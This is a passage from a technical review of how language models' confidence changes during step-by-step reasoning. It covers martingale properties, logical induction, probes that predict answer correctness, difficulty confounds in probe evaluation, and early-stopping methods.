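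Successful reasoning should therefore move confidence toward zero or one. This movement is a fault when the outcomes don't match the confidence. If the solver moves to 90% but only 60% of its answers are right, its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it had before the extra work. At 90% confidence, more than 70% of the answers have to be right for the score to improve. Training on correct answers can push confidence to the extremes whether or not accuracy rises to match, as a later section describes.

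The same algebra limits how much a calibrated reasoner's confidence can swing. The expected squared changes in the probability of a fixed answer, summed over all steps, equal the total expected improvement in the Brier score. This total can't exceed p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability, so the limit is 0.25 for a solver who starts at 50%. A single swing from 80% to 20% has a squared change of 0.36. A model whose confidence in one answer routinely swung between those values several times in a trace would break the limit, even if its average confidence stayed flat, because each return swing would be predictable.

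Commitment depends on the answer the model eventually gives, so it follows neither rule. A later section describes the curves that researchers have observed.

### Why mathematics is a harder case

The derivation of the martingale property assumes that the solver can be unsure what further work will show. But a reasoner that obeyed all the laws of probability would, as explained earlier, already be certain that the remainder is 9. Its confidence would never change, so it would satisfy the martingale property trivially. A solver that is 60% confident already violates those laws, so it is fair to ask why it should satisfy one of their consequences.

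The frequency argument partly answers this question. If confidence on a set of mathematics problems predictably rises, it is miscalibrated either before or after the rise, even though each answer is logically settled. But this assessment comes after the answers are marked, so a solver cannot use it to choose a confidence level beforehand.

Work on how confidence should change during reasoning predates language models. Garrabrant and colleagues trace two of its ideas to Good's 1950 work. The first is that a reasoner should be able to compute its probabilities and refine them. This refinement never quite ends, because more thinking can always uncover more logical facts. The second is a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could satisfy. On this view, thought alone can justify changing a probability.

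Hacking proposed in 1967 that personal probability should make more realistic demands. Garrabrant and colleagues place his work among proposals that relax the rule about logical consequences until the reasoner has proved the implication. The solver may then stay at 60% until it has derived the remainder, when it has to give up that figure. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open which probability to assign before the proof. A solver at 60% and a solver at 3% would both be allowed.

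Hacking also questioned the Dutch book argument, which is often used to defend the standard laws. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them, and de Finetti and others argued that rational probabilities are those that no bookmaker can exploit in this way. But if a solver charges 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the remainder is 9, a bookmaker who has calculated that it is 9 can buy the ticket and make a certain profit of 40 cents. To be safe from every bookmaker, the solver would have to know all of mathematics. Hacking, and Eells in 1990, called for a weaker standard, and Garrabrant and colleagues developed one by limiting how much computation the bookmaker can do.

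### What logical induction guarantees

In their framework, each mathematical sentence is a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it must buy and sell. Each day a slow deductive process adds to a list of proven theorems, the reasoner publishes new prices, and traders respond. The criterion, as stated in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), is that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time and who risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits. Polynomial time means the trader's daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

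For example, a reasoner might keep the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day would gain 50 cents on each once the proof appears, and the total profit would grow without limit, so this reasoner fails the test. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can pass it. Roughly, the algorithm combines all the eligible traders into one and searches each day for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

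*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only on proof, its prices would reflect whether a sentence is provable, which differs from whether it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by valuing a trader's holdings in every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The difference matters for sentences that nobody can prove or refute, but it matters little for contest problems with a numerical answer, where a proof exists.

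The criterion implies that the price of every sentence eventually settles, because if it kept crossing from below some level to well above it, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices form consistent probabilities, with every theorem at one and every refutable sentence at zero. Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. From some day on, the prices will be close to one for each new claim that the program's nth output is 0, 1 or 2, long before anyone could run the program to check.

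Theorem 4.12.2 of *Logical Induction*, "No Expected Net Update", is the counterpart of the martingale property. For a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a computer can generate efficiently, and a later day f(n),

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)].

The left side is the probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n. The right side is the expectation, also on day n, of what that probability will be on day f(n). The gap between the two shrinks to zero as n grows. This is an argument that a reasoner like the solver at 60%, with limited computation and uncertainty about settled facts, should still not expect its probabilities to drift.

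But the theorem concerns an endless sequence of sentences, and it allows a gap of any size for any finite number of them. Garrabrant and colleagues put no bound on how long convergence may take, so the probability assigned to a given sentence on a given day can be badly wrong. They describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because it uses computing time inefficiently and has no way to choose which questions to work on. Nobody has shown that a language model satisfies the criterion, so their proofs don't apply to one.

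Even calibration is guaranteed only if the fraction of sentences that turn out true settles toward a limit. In that case, if the reasoner gives prices near 80% infinitely often, about 80% of those sentences will be true in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a case where the fraction doesn't settle, using sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a group are true or all are false, depending on whether one distant digit of π is even. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, but after a group of a billion has come out true, the reasoner looks badly calibrated. A benchmark can have a mild version of this problem. If 100 test questions depend on one lemma that a model can't settle, 60% confidence in each may be reasonable, even though nearly all of the answers will be right or wrong together.

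### Measuring drift in language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property into a statistic. They took the probability of a fixed proposition before and after some reasoning and fitted a straight line to the change:

b_after − b_before = β₀ + β₁ · b_before + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If the expected change is zero at every starting probability, the slope is zero. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern called belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.10, a proposition that starts at 80% gains, on average, 5 percentage points relative to one that starts at 30%.

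They tested six models on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Each slope is per reasoning step, so the effect over a whole trace may be larger. Telling the model to consider that it might be wrong made almost no difference. Across all the experiments, the average slope was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 without any such prompt.

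He and colleagues measured belief with a second model, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. The prompt asked it for its own assessment as an independent observer. The scores may therefore show how a one-sided argument sways a reader, rather than how the confidence of the model that wrote it changes. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of two people at 0.88 and 0.72, but the people were also judging the text from outside.

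The slope is also an incomplete test. If reasoning raised every probability by 10 points, the slope would be zero and the whole error would appear in β₀. A positive slope also doesn't show whether the initial or final probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model starts at 40% for propositions that are true 20% of the time and at 60% for propositions that are true 80% of the time. If reasoning takes it to 20% and 80%, the slope is 2, although the final probabilities are perfectly calibrated and only the initial ones were too cautious. Comparing the probabilities with outcomes can distinguish these cases. In forecasting, He and colleagues found that slopes further from zero went with worse Brier scores, which supports their interpretation there. They did not establish such a link for paper decisions, and the Reddit opinions have no outcomes to check.

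He and colleagues did not test mathematics, where a solver can often check a step conclusively. Their method would carry over if researchers followed one candidate answer, such as 210, from the point where it first appeared. It would fail if they tracked confidence in the current best answer, because a perfect solver who always ended at 100% would have a slope of −1 on that measure. The lower its confidence started, the further it would rise. He and colleagues also say that they did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning. The one such model they included, DeepSeek-R1, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others, so their averages may not hold for reasoning models.

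In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer the same multiple-choice question 100 times in a row, one letter per line, and computed the probability of each option for the next line given the lines so far. Under the martingale property, the expected probabilities many lines ahead should equal those for the next line. For Llama-3.1-8B on a commonsense question, the average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. The drift shrank when they first put five independently sampled answers into the prompt, and shrank further after they fine-tuned the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

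Earlier answers in such a list contain no new facts about the question, so this drift isn't progress toward a solution. Removing the drift did not reliably improve calibration. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.125 when Kim and colleagues asked it directly. After fine-tuning, its ECE was 0.085 with five sampled answers in the prompt, but 0.194 with one. They conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound Bayesian inference but does not guarantee calibration. For example, a model that gave 95% to the same wrong option on every line would have no drift.

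Kim and colleagues also used GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. They had OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, write a series of complete solutions to each of 50 problems. They turned each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaged the embeddings at each place in the series over repeated runs. They then measured how similar each average was to the one five solutions later. Similarity increased over the series, which shows that the solutions became more alike, but this could reflect their wording or layout as much as their mathematics. The experiment does not measure the probability that any answer is correct, and it compares finished solutions rather than following confidence within a single trace.

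## Whether confidence partway through predicts a correct answer

Most direct evidence on whether confidence partway through a trace predicts correctness comes from probes. Zhang and colleagues, using the method described earlier, trained probes to estimate the chance that each intermediate answer is correct. They used six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Five are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic questions). They trained a separate probe for each combination of model and dataset.

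The probes separated correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 throughout, although one of their tables gives 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on KnowLogic. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored above 0.9 on AIME. ECE was 0.10 or lower in 21 of the 24 combinations. The exceptions were the smallest Qwen model on AIME (0.14), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME (0.13) and QwQ-32B on MATH (0.13). Many of the chosen probes were linear, so they needed only a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

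The AIME results rest on little data. Zhang and colleagues trained on the exams from 1983 to 2024 and tested on the 30 problems from 2025. They discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens, which left 25 test problems and 104 intermediate answers for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A probe could also separate correct from incorrect answers well without giving useful probabilities. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AIME, the probe had an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.11. Its accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the intermediate answers were correct, so forecasting 12% for every answer would also have given a Brier score of about 0.11.

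A probe is more useful if it also works on problems unlike those in its training data. For the same Llama model, a probe trained on MATH did as well on GSM8K as one trained on GSM8K itself. Transfer to AIME was much worse for calibration than for ranking:

| Training data | AUROC on AIME | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| MATH | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic | 0.81 | 0.31 |

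The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers as well as the AIME probe did, but had three times its calibration error. Part of the reason is probably that a probe learns how often answers in its training data are correct. The share of correct answers was 77% on MATH and 71% on GSM8K, far above the rate on the AIME test. It was only 44% on KnowLogic, so this can't be the whole explanation. In the other five models, probes trained on other datasets had an ECE between 0.05 and 0.23 on AIME.

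Zhang and colleagues also found signs of whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, accuracy in predicting whether the next intermediate answer would be correct peaked at 79%. It was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk of reasoning that led to the answer, and about 69% halfway through. Those early figures are below the 77% that calling every answer correct would have scored on the training data. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the imbalance between correct and incorrect answers, also rose as the model got closer to the answer.

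The signal was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthens it. But the chat model's probe was trained on at most about 1,000 answers, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe, because the chat model gave only one answer per problem.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, looked for a signal much earlier in the trace. Qwen3-8B wrote one trace for each of 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems, and David trained linear probes to predict final correctness from the hidden states after a fixed number of tokens. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens and stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first 100. A baseline that used prefix length and next-token uncertainty reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens. The probes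 did worse on longer prefixes, which David attributes to easy problems dropping out as their traces end.

Four tokens are barely enough for an opening such as "Okay, so I", so nearly all of the information must have come from the question. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting correctness from the group label alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. The probe also predicted correctness within each group, with an AUROC after four tokens of 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, but this may reflect differences in difficulty between problems in the same group.

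David stopped every trace at 512 tokens, which makes the result harder to interpret. When Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) allowed the same model up to 16,000 tokens in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, it solved 94.4% of 500 MATH problems, using about 5,100 tokens on average. So many of the failures in David's data were probably unfinished solutions, and the probe may have been predicting whether a solution would be short.

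### Separating the problem from the attempt

A probe could achieve a high AUROC and a low ECE just by detecting how hard each problem is, so neither score shows that it can detect whether an attempt is sound. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one ten times each, and solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A forecaster who never reads a trace gives every attempt at the easy problem a 90% chance of being correct and every attempt at the hard one a 10% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so ECE is zero. AUROC compares each correct attempt with each incorrect one, which makes 100 pairs here. The forecaster ranks 81 pairs correctly, because the correct attempt is at the easy problem and the incorrect one is at the hard problem, and ranks one pair the wrong way round. The other 18 pairs are ties, which count as half, because both attempts are at the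 same problem. AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the score into two parts:

AUROC = λ · AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) · AUROC between problems,

where λ is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or 0.99. Any forecast that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. With one attempt per problem, as in David's study, λ is zero, so AUROC says nothing about whether the probe can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one.

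Predictions based only on a problem's difficulty can perform as well as published probes. Bulut took 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems and scored each attempt by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. These scores predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt to use.

Bulut repeated David's test on a public dataset with 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems, all by one of the 7-billion-parameter models that Zhang and colleagues had used. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC across problems was 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Bulut then compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems that had enough of both. The same probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). Within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points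 Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens.

The reconstruction does not fully match the original. In Bulut's data, AUROC across problems fell to about 0.55 by 32 tokens, while in David's it stayed near 0.8 for much longer. The two studies used different models and limits on trace length. But they disagree about how long information about the problem remains readable, and David's design could not detect information about the attempt at any point.

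A probe trained on many problems might learn how difficult each problem is, because that is easiest to learn, and miss a weaker signal about the individual attempt. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what remained. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.556 after 32 tokens and between 0.52 and 0.54 at later points. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each problem. After four tokens, these probes worked well on only three of the 22 problems, all three of which the model usually solved. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered with little reasoning.

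Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a larger difference between attempts. Kirin gave synthetic logic questions to Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe was trained to predict correctness from the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Difficulty could explain much of that result, because on a second set of questions, token confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the hidden states. But when a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question were compared, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, which difficulty could not explain.

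Kirin's within-question figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because it comes from 73 pairs. The same test was inconclusive on GSM8K, where the model was nearly always right. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the visible text contained much of the information. Kirin's result may differ from Bulut's partly because Kirin's model was further through its answer. Kirin's answers were at most 448 tokens long, so 48 tokens was more than a tenth of the way through, while Bulut's probes read the first few hundred tokens of attempts at mathematics problems that could run to many thousands.

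A probe should be able to detect more later in an attempt. Bulut selected 13 long prefixes by one model from which continuations usually succeeded. Nine of them allowed a comparison between continuing and starting again with the same total number of tokens. Continuing succeeded more often for all nine, by a median of 31 percentage points. Selecting prefixes that had done well exaggerates the advantage, but an attempt's chance of success can clearly differ from that of a fresh attempt at the same problem.

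These findings do not overturn those of Zhang and colleagues, who read hidden states at intermediate answers rather than near the beginning. One trace in their data can contain both wrong and right answers, and a probe that detected only the problem's difficulty could not tell them apart. But they did not report how well their probe ranks answers to the same problem, or how well a forecast from the question alone would do. Bulut predicts that both checks would make their results look considerably weaker. Their AUROC above 0.9 on AIME may therefore be due in good part to differences between the 25 problems.

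### Finding the step where an attempt fails

Subhnil and colleagues used far more data, about 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe read each trace up to its final step and predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had set in advance for concluding that the hidden states held extra information. After they removed the part of the probe's score that five variables could explain, including trace length and problem difficulty, its AUROC was 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger. This control is weaker than comparing attempts at the same problem, because it removes only the differences in difficulty that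 the chosen variables measure.

They also tested whether the probe's output could be used to identify why an attempt failed. For every incorrect trace, they estimated the continuation success rate at many points and called a point recoverable if the rate was above 10% there or at any later point. The table shows the share of incorrect traces that the probe rated at least 50% likely to be correct at the final step.

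| Type of failed trace | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Became unrecoverable partway | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe most often gave high confidence to wrong attempts when the model had almost no chance of rescuing them. It was still very well calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger, because most traces were correct and high confidence was usually justified. The probe may have made more of these errors on unrecoverable traces because a trace that has settled on a wrong answer looks much like one that has settled on a right answer, while a recoverable trace still shows signs of doubt. However, a second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, gave lower scores to unrecoverable traces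 than to recoverable ones, so the ordering depends on how the probe is trained and not only on the model.

Locating the step at which a trace became unrecoverable was harder still. This step tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the way through. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several probes gave a 2.6-point improvement under one training setting and no clear improvement under the other. For the larger model, the only probe they tried was right at most 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the rule.

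The hidden states may still contain the information. Subhnil and colleagues located the critical steps from rough estimates of the continuation success rate, so some of their labels are probably wrong, and even a perfect probe would appear to make errors. In about half of the traces, the hidden state they used for the final step came from an earlier step. For now, a drop in a probe's confidence is not a reliable way to find the mistake.

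### Right answers in the hidden states of failed attempts

A failed trace could also contain information about the right answer that the model does not use. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using GSM8K and two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had the model solve each problem step by step. Then they asked it for the answer alone and, in one layer, replaced the hidden state at the end of this prompt with that of a single token from the worked solution. They repeated this replacement, called a patch, for every token of the solution and about half of the model's layers.

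Llama answered 84.6% of the problems correctly with working and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer. These included all but six of the roughly 200 that Llama had got wrong with working.

This figure is less surprising given the size of the search. A 150-token solution allows about 2,400 patches. If each had an independent 1 in 500 chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same magnitude, 20.7% still gave the correct answer. Most of the successes therefore depended on the content of the hidden state, but about a fifth did not.

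The patched model could also write several hundred tokens before it answered. Llama was correct 62.5% of the time when a patch led it to write out a full solution, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final answer. Patches from the first quarter of the working succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for patches from the last quarter. Both results suggest that many patches made the model work through the problem again, rather than revealing an answer it had already found.

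Identifying successful patches requires an answer key, so this method cannot predict correctness without one. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that successful patches were more common when the original solution was correct. In 82% of random pairs of one problem the model had solved and one it had failed, the solved problem had the higher proportion of successful patches. But each pair compared different problems, so difficulty could again explain the result.

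### Stopping early

In early stopping, a program returns the model's current answer once a confidence reading passes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried this with their 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, using the probe for the reading. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full traces. With a threshold of 0.90, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. They also tried stopping after the same number of intermediate answers on every problem. This gave an accuracy of roughly 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.80, which used about as many tokens.

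The saving shows that the probe is useful, but it does not show that the probe can distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones. A probe that detected only a problem's difficulty would also beat a rule that allows the same number of answers to every problem, because it would stop the model at its first answer to an easy problem and let it continue on a hard one. One could test for this by setting a limit on the number of answers for each problem from an estimate of its difficulty, and checking whether the probe still does better than this difficulty-based limit.

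DEER needs no trained probe. When the model writes a word such as "wait", DEER makes it state a trial answer, then ends the reasoning if that answer's confidence score (described in an earlier section) is high enough. The experiments in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used a threshold of 0.9.

Xiang and colleagues compared DEER with full reasoning on Qwen3 models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DEER halved the number of tokens on 500 MATH problems and reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 93.4%. On olympiad problems, it used 37% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.4%.

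DEER needs an extra safeguard even to achieve these results. Its developers noticed that Qwen3 models were too confident in their trial answers, so they added a requirement that the model itself produce the marker that ends its reasoning after the trial answer. Xiang and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on the MATH problems. Stopping on confidence alone was less accurate than stopping on the marker alone or requiring both.

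This is probably because DEER's score, like token confidence, can be high for a wrong trial answer when that number already appears in the working. The end marker carries different information, because the model could have gone on to check its work instead.

Xiang and colleagues give the model its reasoning so far in a new prompt and ask it to rate, from 0 to 100, whether that reasoning is sufficient. Their program stops the reasoning only at a rating of 100, because lower thresholds reduced accuracy. Across five benchmarks, this shortened traces by 29% to 35%, and average accuracy changed by −0.9 to +0.4 points. Asking for the rating inside the trace instead of in a new prompt led to longer traces and slightly lower accuracy on the MATH problems.

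Although DEER used fewer tokens in the same tests, it raised the average time per MATH problem from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to DEER's frequent trial answers and partly to software that held up each problem in a batch until the others were ready.

Tan and colleagues applied similar rules before any reasoning began, to decide whether a model could skip it. The results varied widely. On the 2025 AIME, DEER cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's token use by 45% without reducing accuracy, but cut a 7-billion-parameter model's by only 3%. On MATH, asking the larger model to state its confidence in words lowered its accuracy from 93.0% to 82.6%, because it skipped reasoning on about three quarters of the problems. The probe-based rule lowered accuracy by less than one point, but skipped reasoning on only 8% of the problems.

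### Why a threshold needs calibration

A program with ten finished attempts at a problem can return the one with the highest confidence. It needs only the ranking of the ten readings, so squaring them all would not change its choice. A program that follows a single trace can't rank its current answer against later ones, because they don't exist yet, so it has to decide whether the current reading is high enough to stop. With a threshold of 0.90, it would stop at a reading of 0.92, but if the readings were squared, 0.92 would become 0.85 and it would continue.

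A threshold for stopping early makes sense only if its user knows how often answers above it are correct. So the KnowLogic probe would be suitable for ranking AIME answers but not for stopping at a stated confidence. *LYNX* (2025), which proposes another early-stopping method, calls a fixed threshold such as 0.9 brittle across datasets and sampling temperatures.

A confidence reading can be used to decide when to stop even if it isn't a calibrated probability, as long as someone measures the error rate at the chosen threshold. Suppose a rule stops early on 200 problems with known answers and gets 8 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 4%, but with so few problems the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. A cautious user who wanted at most 5% errors would choose a stricter threshold. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes Thought Calibration, a method that applies this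 reasoning to probes. It chooses a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with a stated level of statistical confidence.

Such guarantees hold only if new problems resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A threshold set on MATH has no guarantee on AIME, where Zhang and colleagues found that confidence was no longer well calibrated. The guarantees also apply only to the average across problems, so a rule can meet its target while making most of its errors on the hardest ones.

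*Conformal Thinking* (2026) notes that in earlier work, most problems in challenging datasets never reach the stopping threshold, so the model uses up its tokens. The paper adds a second rule that ends an attempt when further reasoning is not raising the model's confidence enough.

Calibration is still not enough to decide when to stop. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), which studies models that can vary how much computation they use, cites work showing that calibration alone does not measure the quality of an early-stopping classifier. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right on each of two problems. With more reasoning, its chance would rise to 95% on the first and stay at 70% on the second. Stopping now would lower accuracy by 25 points on the first problem and make no difference on the second, but a rule based only on current confidence would treat them the same.

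## Commitment to an answer before the working is finished

A program can stop a model early without losing accuracy if the model would have given the same answer at the end. To see when an answer stops changing, researchers take the same measurement at many points in one trace and plot it against position. This plot is called a confidence trajectory. Most studies in this section measure commitment, the share of forced answers that match the model's own final answer.

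If commitment starts low and rises as the model works, the working probably helped produce the answer. If commitment is near 1 before the model has written anything, the answer probably didn't depend on the working in that attempt. This early commitment isn't necessarily a fault, since a model asked for 7 × 8 should give the same answer at the start as at the end.

How a model's confidence changes as it reasons depends partly on its training. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, gave three kinds of model multiple-choice questions on common sense, law-school logic and graduate science. Models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's traces changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, often with a sharp rise in confidence near the end. Ordinary chat models changed theirs in 25% of cases, and models trained to reason by reinforcement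 learning in 24%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues caution that confidence that stays flat doesn't prove the model made up its reasons afterwards. The text may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

### Early commitment and flawed working

Gai and colleagues asked whether traces with early commitment contain worse reasoning. They tested an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model, each with 32 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: CSQA (common sense), GPQA (graduate science), LSAT (the law school admission test) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning). For each trace they calculated the rank correlation between the eleven commitment readings and their order. A value of 1 means every reading is higher than the one before, and a value near 0 means there is no trend. They classed traces below 0.4 as prematurely confident. They then used o3-mini to break each trace into statements and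 check each one against the question and the earlier statements.

| Benchmark | Flaws per trace, correlation below 0.4 | Flaws per trace, 0.4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The prematurely confident traces had nearly three times as many flaws as the others on CSQA, a third more on LSAT, and about a tenth more on GPQA and MuSR. Wrong answers don't explain the whole difference. Among correct answers on CSQA, with the threshold at 0.5, 12.5% of the prematurely confident traces had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others.

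The rank correlation is a crude measure of when a model commits to an answer, because it reflects whether the readings rise but not how high they start. A trajectory that climbs from 0.90 to 1.00 in equal steps has a correlation of 1, the same as one that climbs from 0 to 1. A trajectory that is 0 before the model starts and 1 at all ten later checkpoints has a correlation of 0.5, so a model that settles its answer in the first tenth of the trace would count as gradual. Gai and colleagues also tried subtracting late readings from early ones. This measure put more than 87% of the traces in the same group as the rank correlation did, and the gap in flaws between the groups remained.

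The flaw counts depend on the judgement of o3-mini, and at least one published example is doubtful. In that example, the question is which idea a man named James might not like. The model wrote that James would probably favour option D and then chose option A, with commitment of at least 92% throughout. Choosing A is consistent with this reasoning, since an idea James would favour is a bad answer to the question, but Gai and colleagues present the choice as contradicting the reasoning.

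None of the four benchmarks is mathematical. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often come with invalid traces, more often on harder problems, but it did not address when the model commits to an answer. Gai and colleagues' closest test to mathematics used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, on which they sorted 100 attempts by a small model. Of the prematurely confident attempts, 37.3% contained a flaw, compared with 11.8% of the others. For this test, however, they measured agreement with the true answer instead of the attempt's own final answer. An attempt that never gets near the true answer has readings close to 0 throughout and so no upward trend, which puts many plain failures in the "premature" group. Among correct attempts only, where the two measures coincide, the figures were 13.3% and 6.2%, a difference of a few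 attempts.

### Rewarding a later arrival at the answer

Gai and colleagues turned the trajectory into a training signal, which they call progressive confidence shaping. GRPO gives each attempt a score, called its advantage, according to how its reward compares with that of other attempts at the same problem. The new method adjusts this score. It cuts the trace at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, samples ten forced answers at each point, and records the fractions c₁, …, c₆ that match the true answer. Then

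new advantage = old advantage − η · (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆),

where η sets the strength of the adjustment. Correct forced answers in the first half of the trace lower the score, and correct ones in the second half raise it. With η = 1, some simple trajectories give these adjustments:

| Fraction correct at the six points | Change in advantage |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
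| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | +0.70 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | +0.90 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | +0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.90 |

Despite its name, the method gives the largest bonus for a sudden jump in confidence halfway through, not for steady growth. It gives no bonus to a model that has the answer from the start or to one that never reaches it.

On a hard version of Countdown, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 61.1% accuracy with the new method and 19.1% with ordinary GRPO. The share of traces with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

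Part of the gain on the hard version is probably unrelated to early commitment. Ordinary GRPO gives no credit to a failed attempt even if forced answers late in the trace were correct, whereas the new method rewards it. When Gai and colleagues applied the adjustment only to attempts that ended correct, accuracy still rose by 24.0 points, compared with 42.0 for the full method. So discouraging the model from reaching the right answer early does seem to help on this puzzle.

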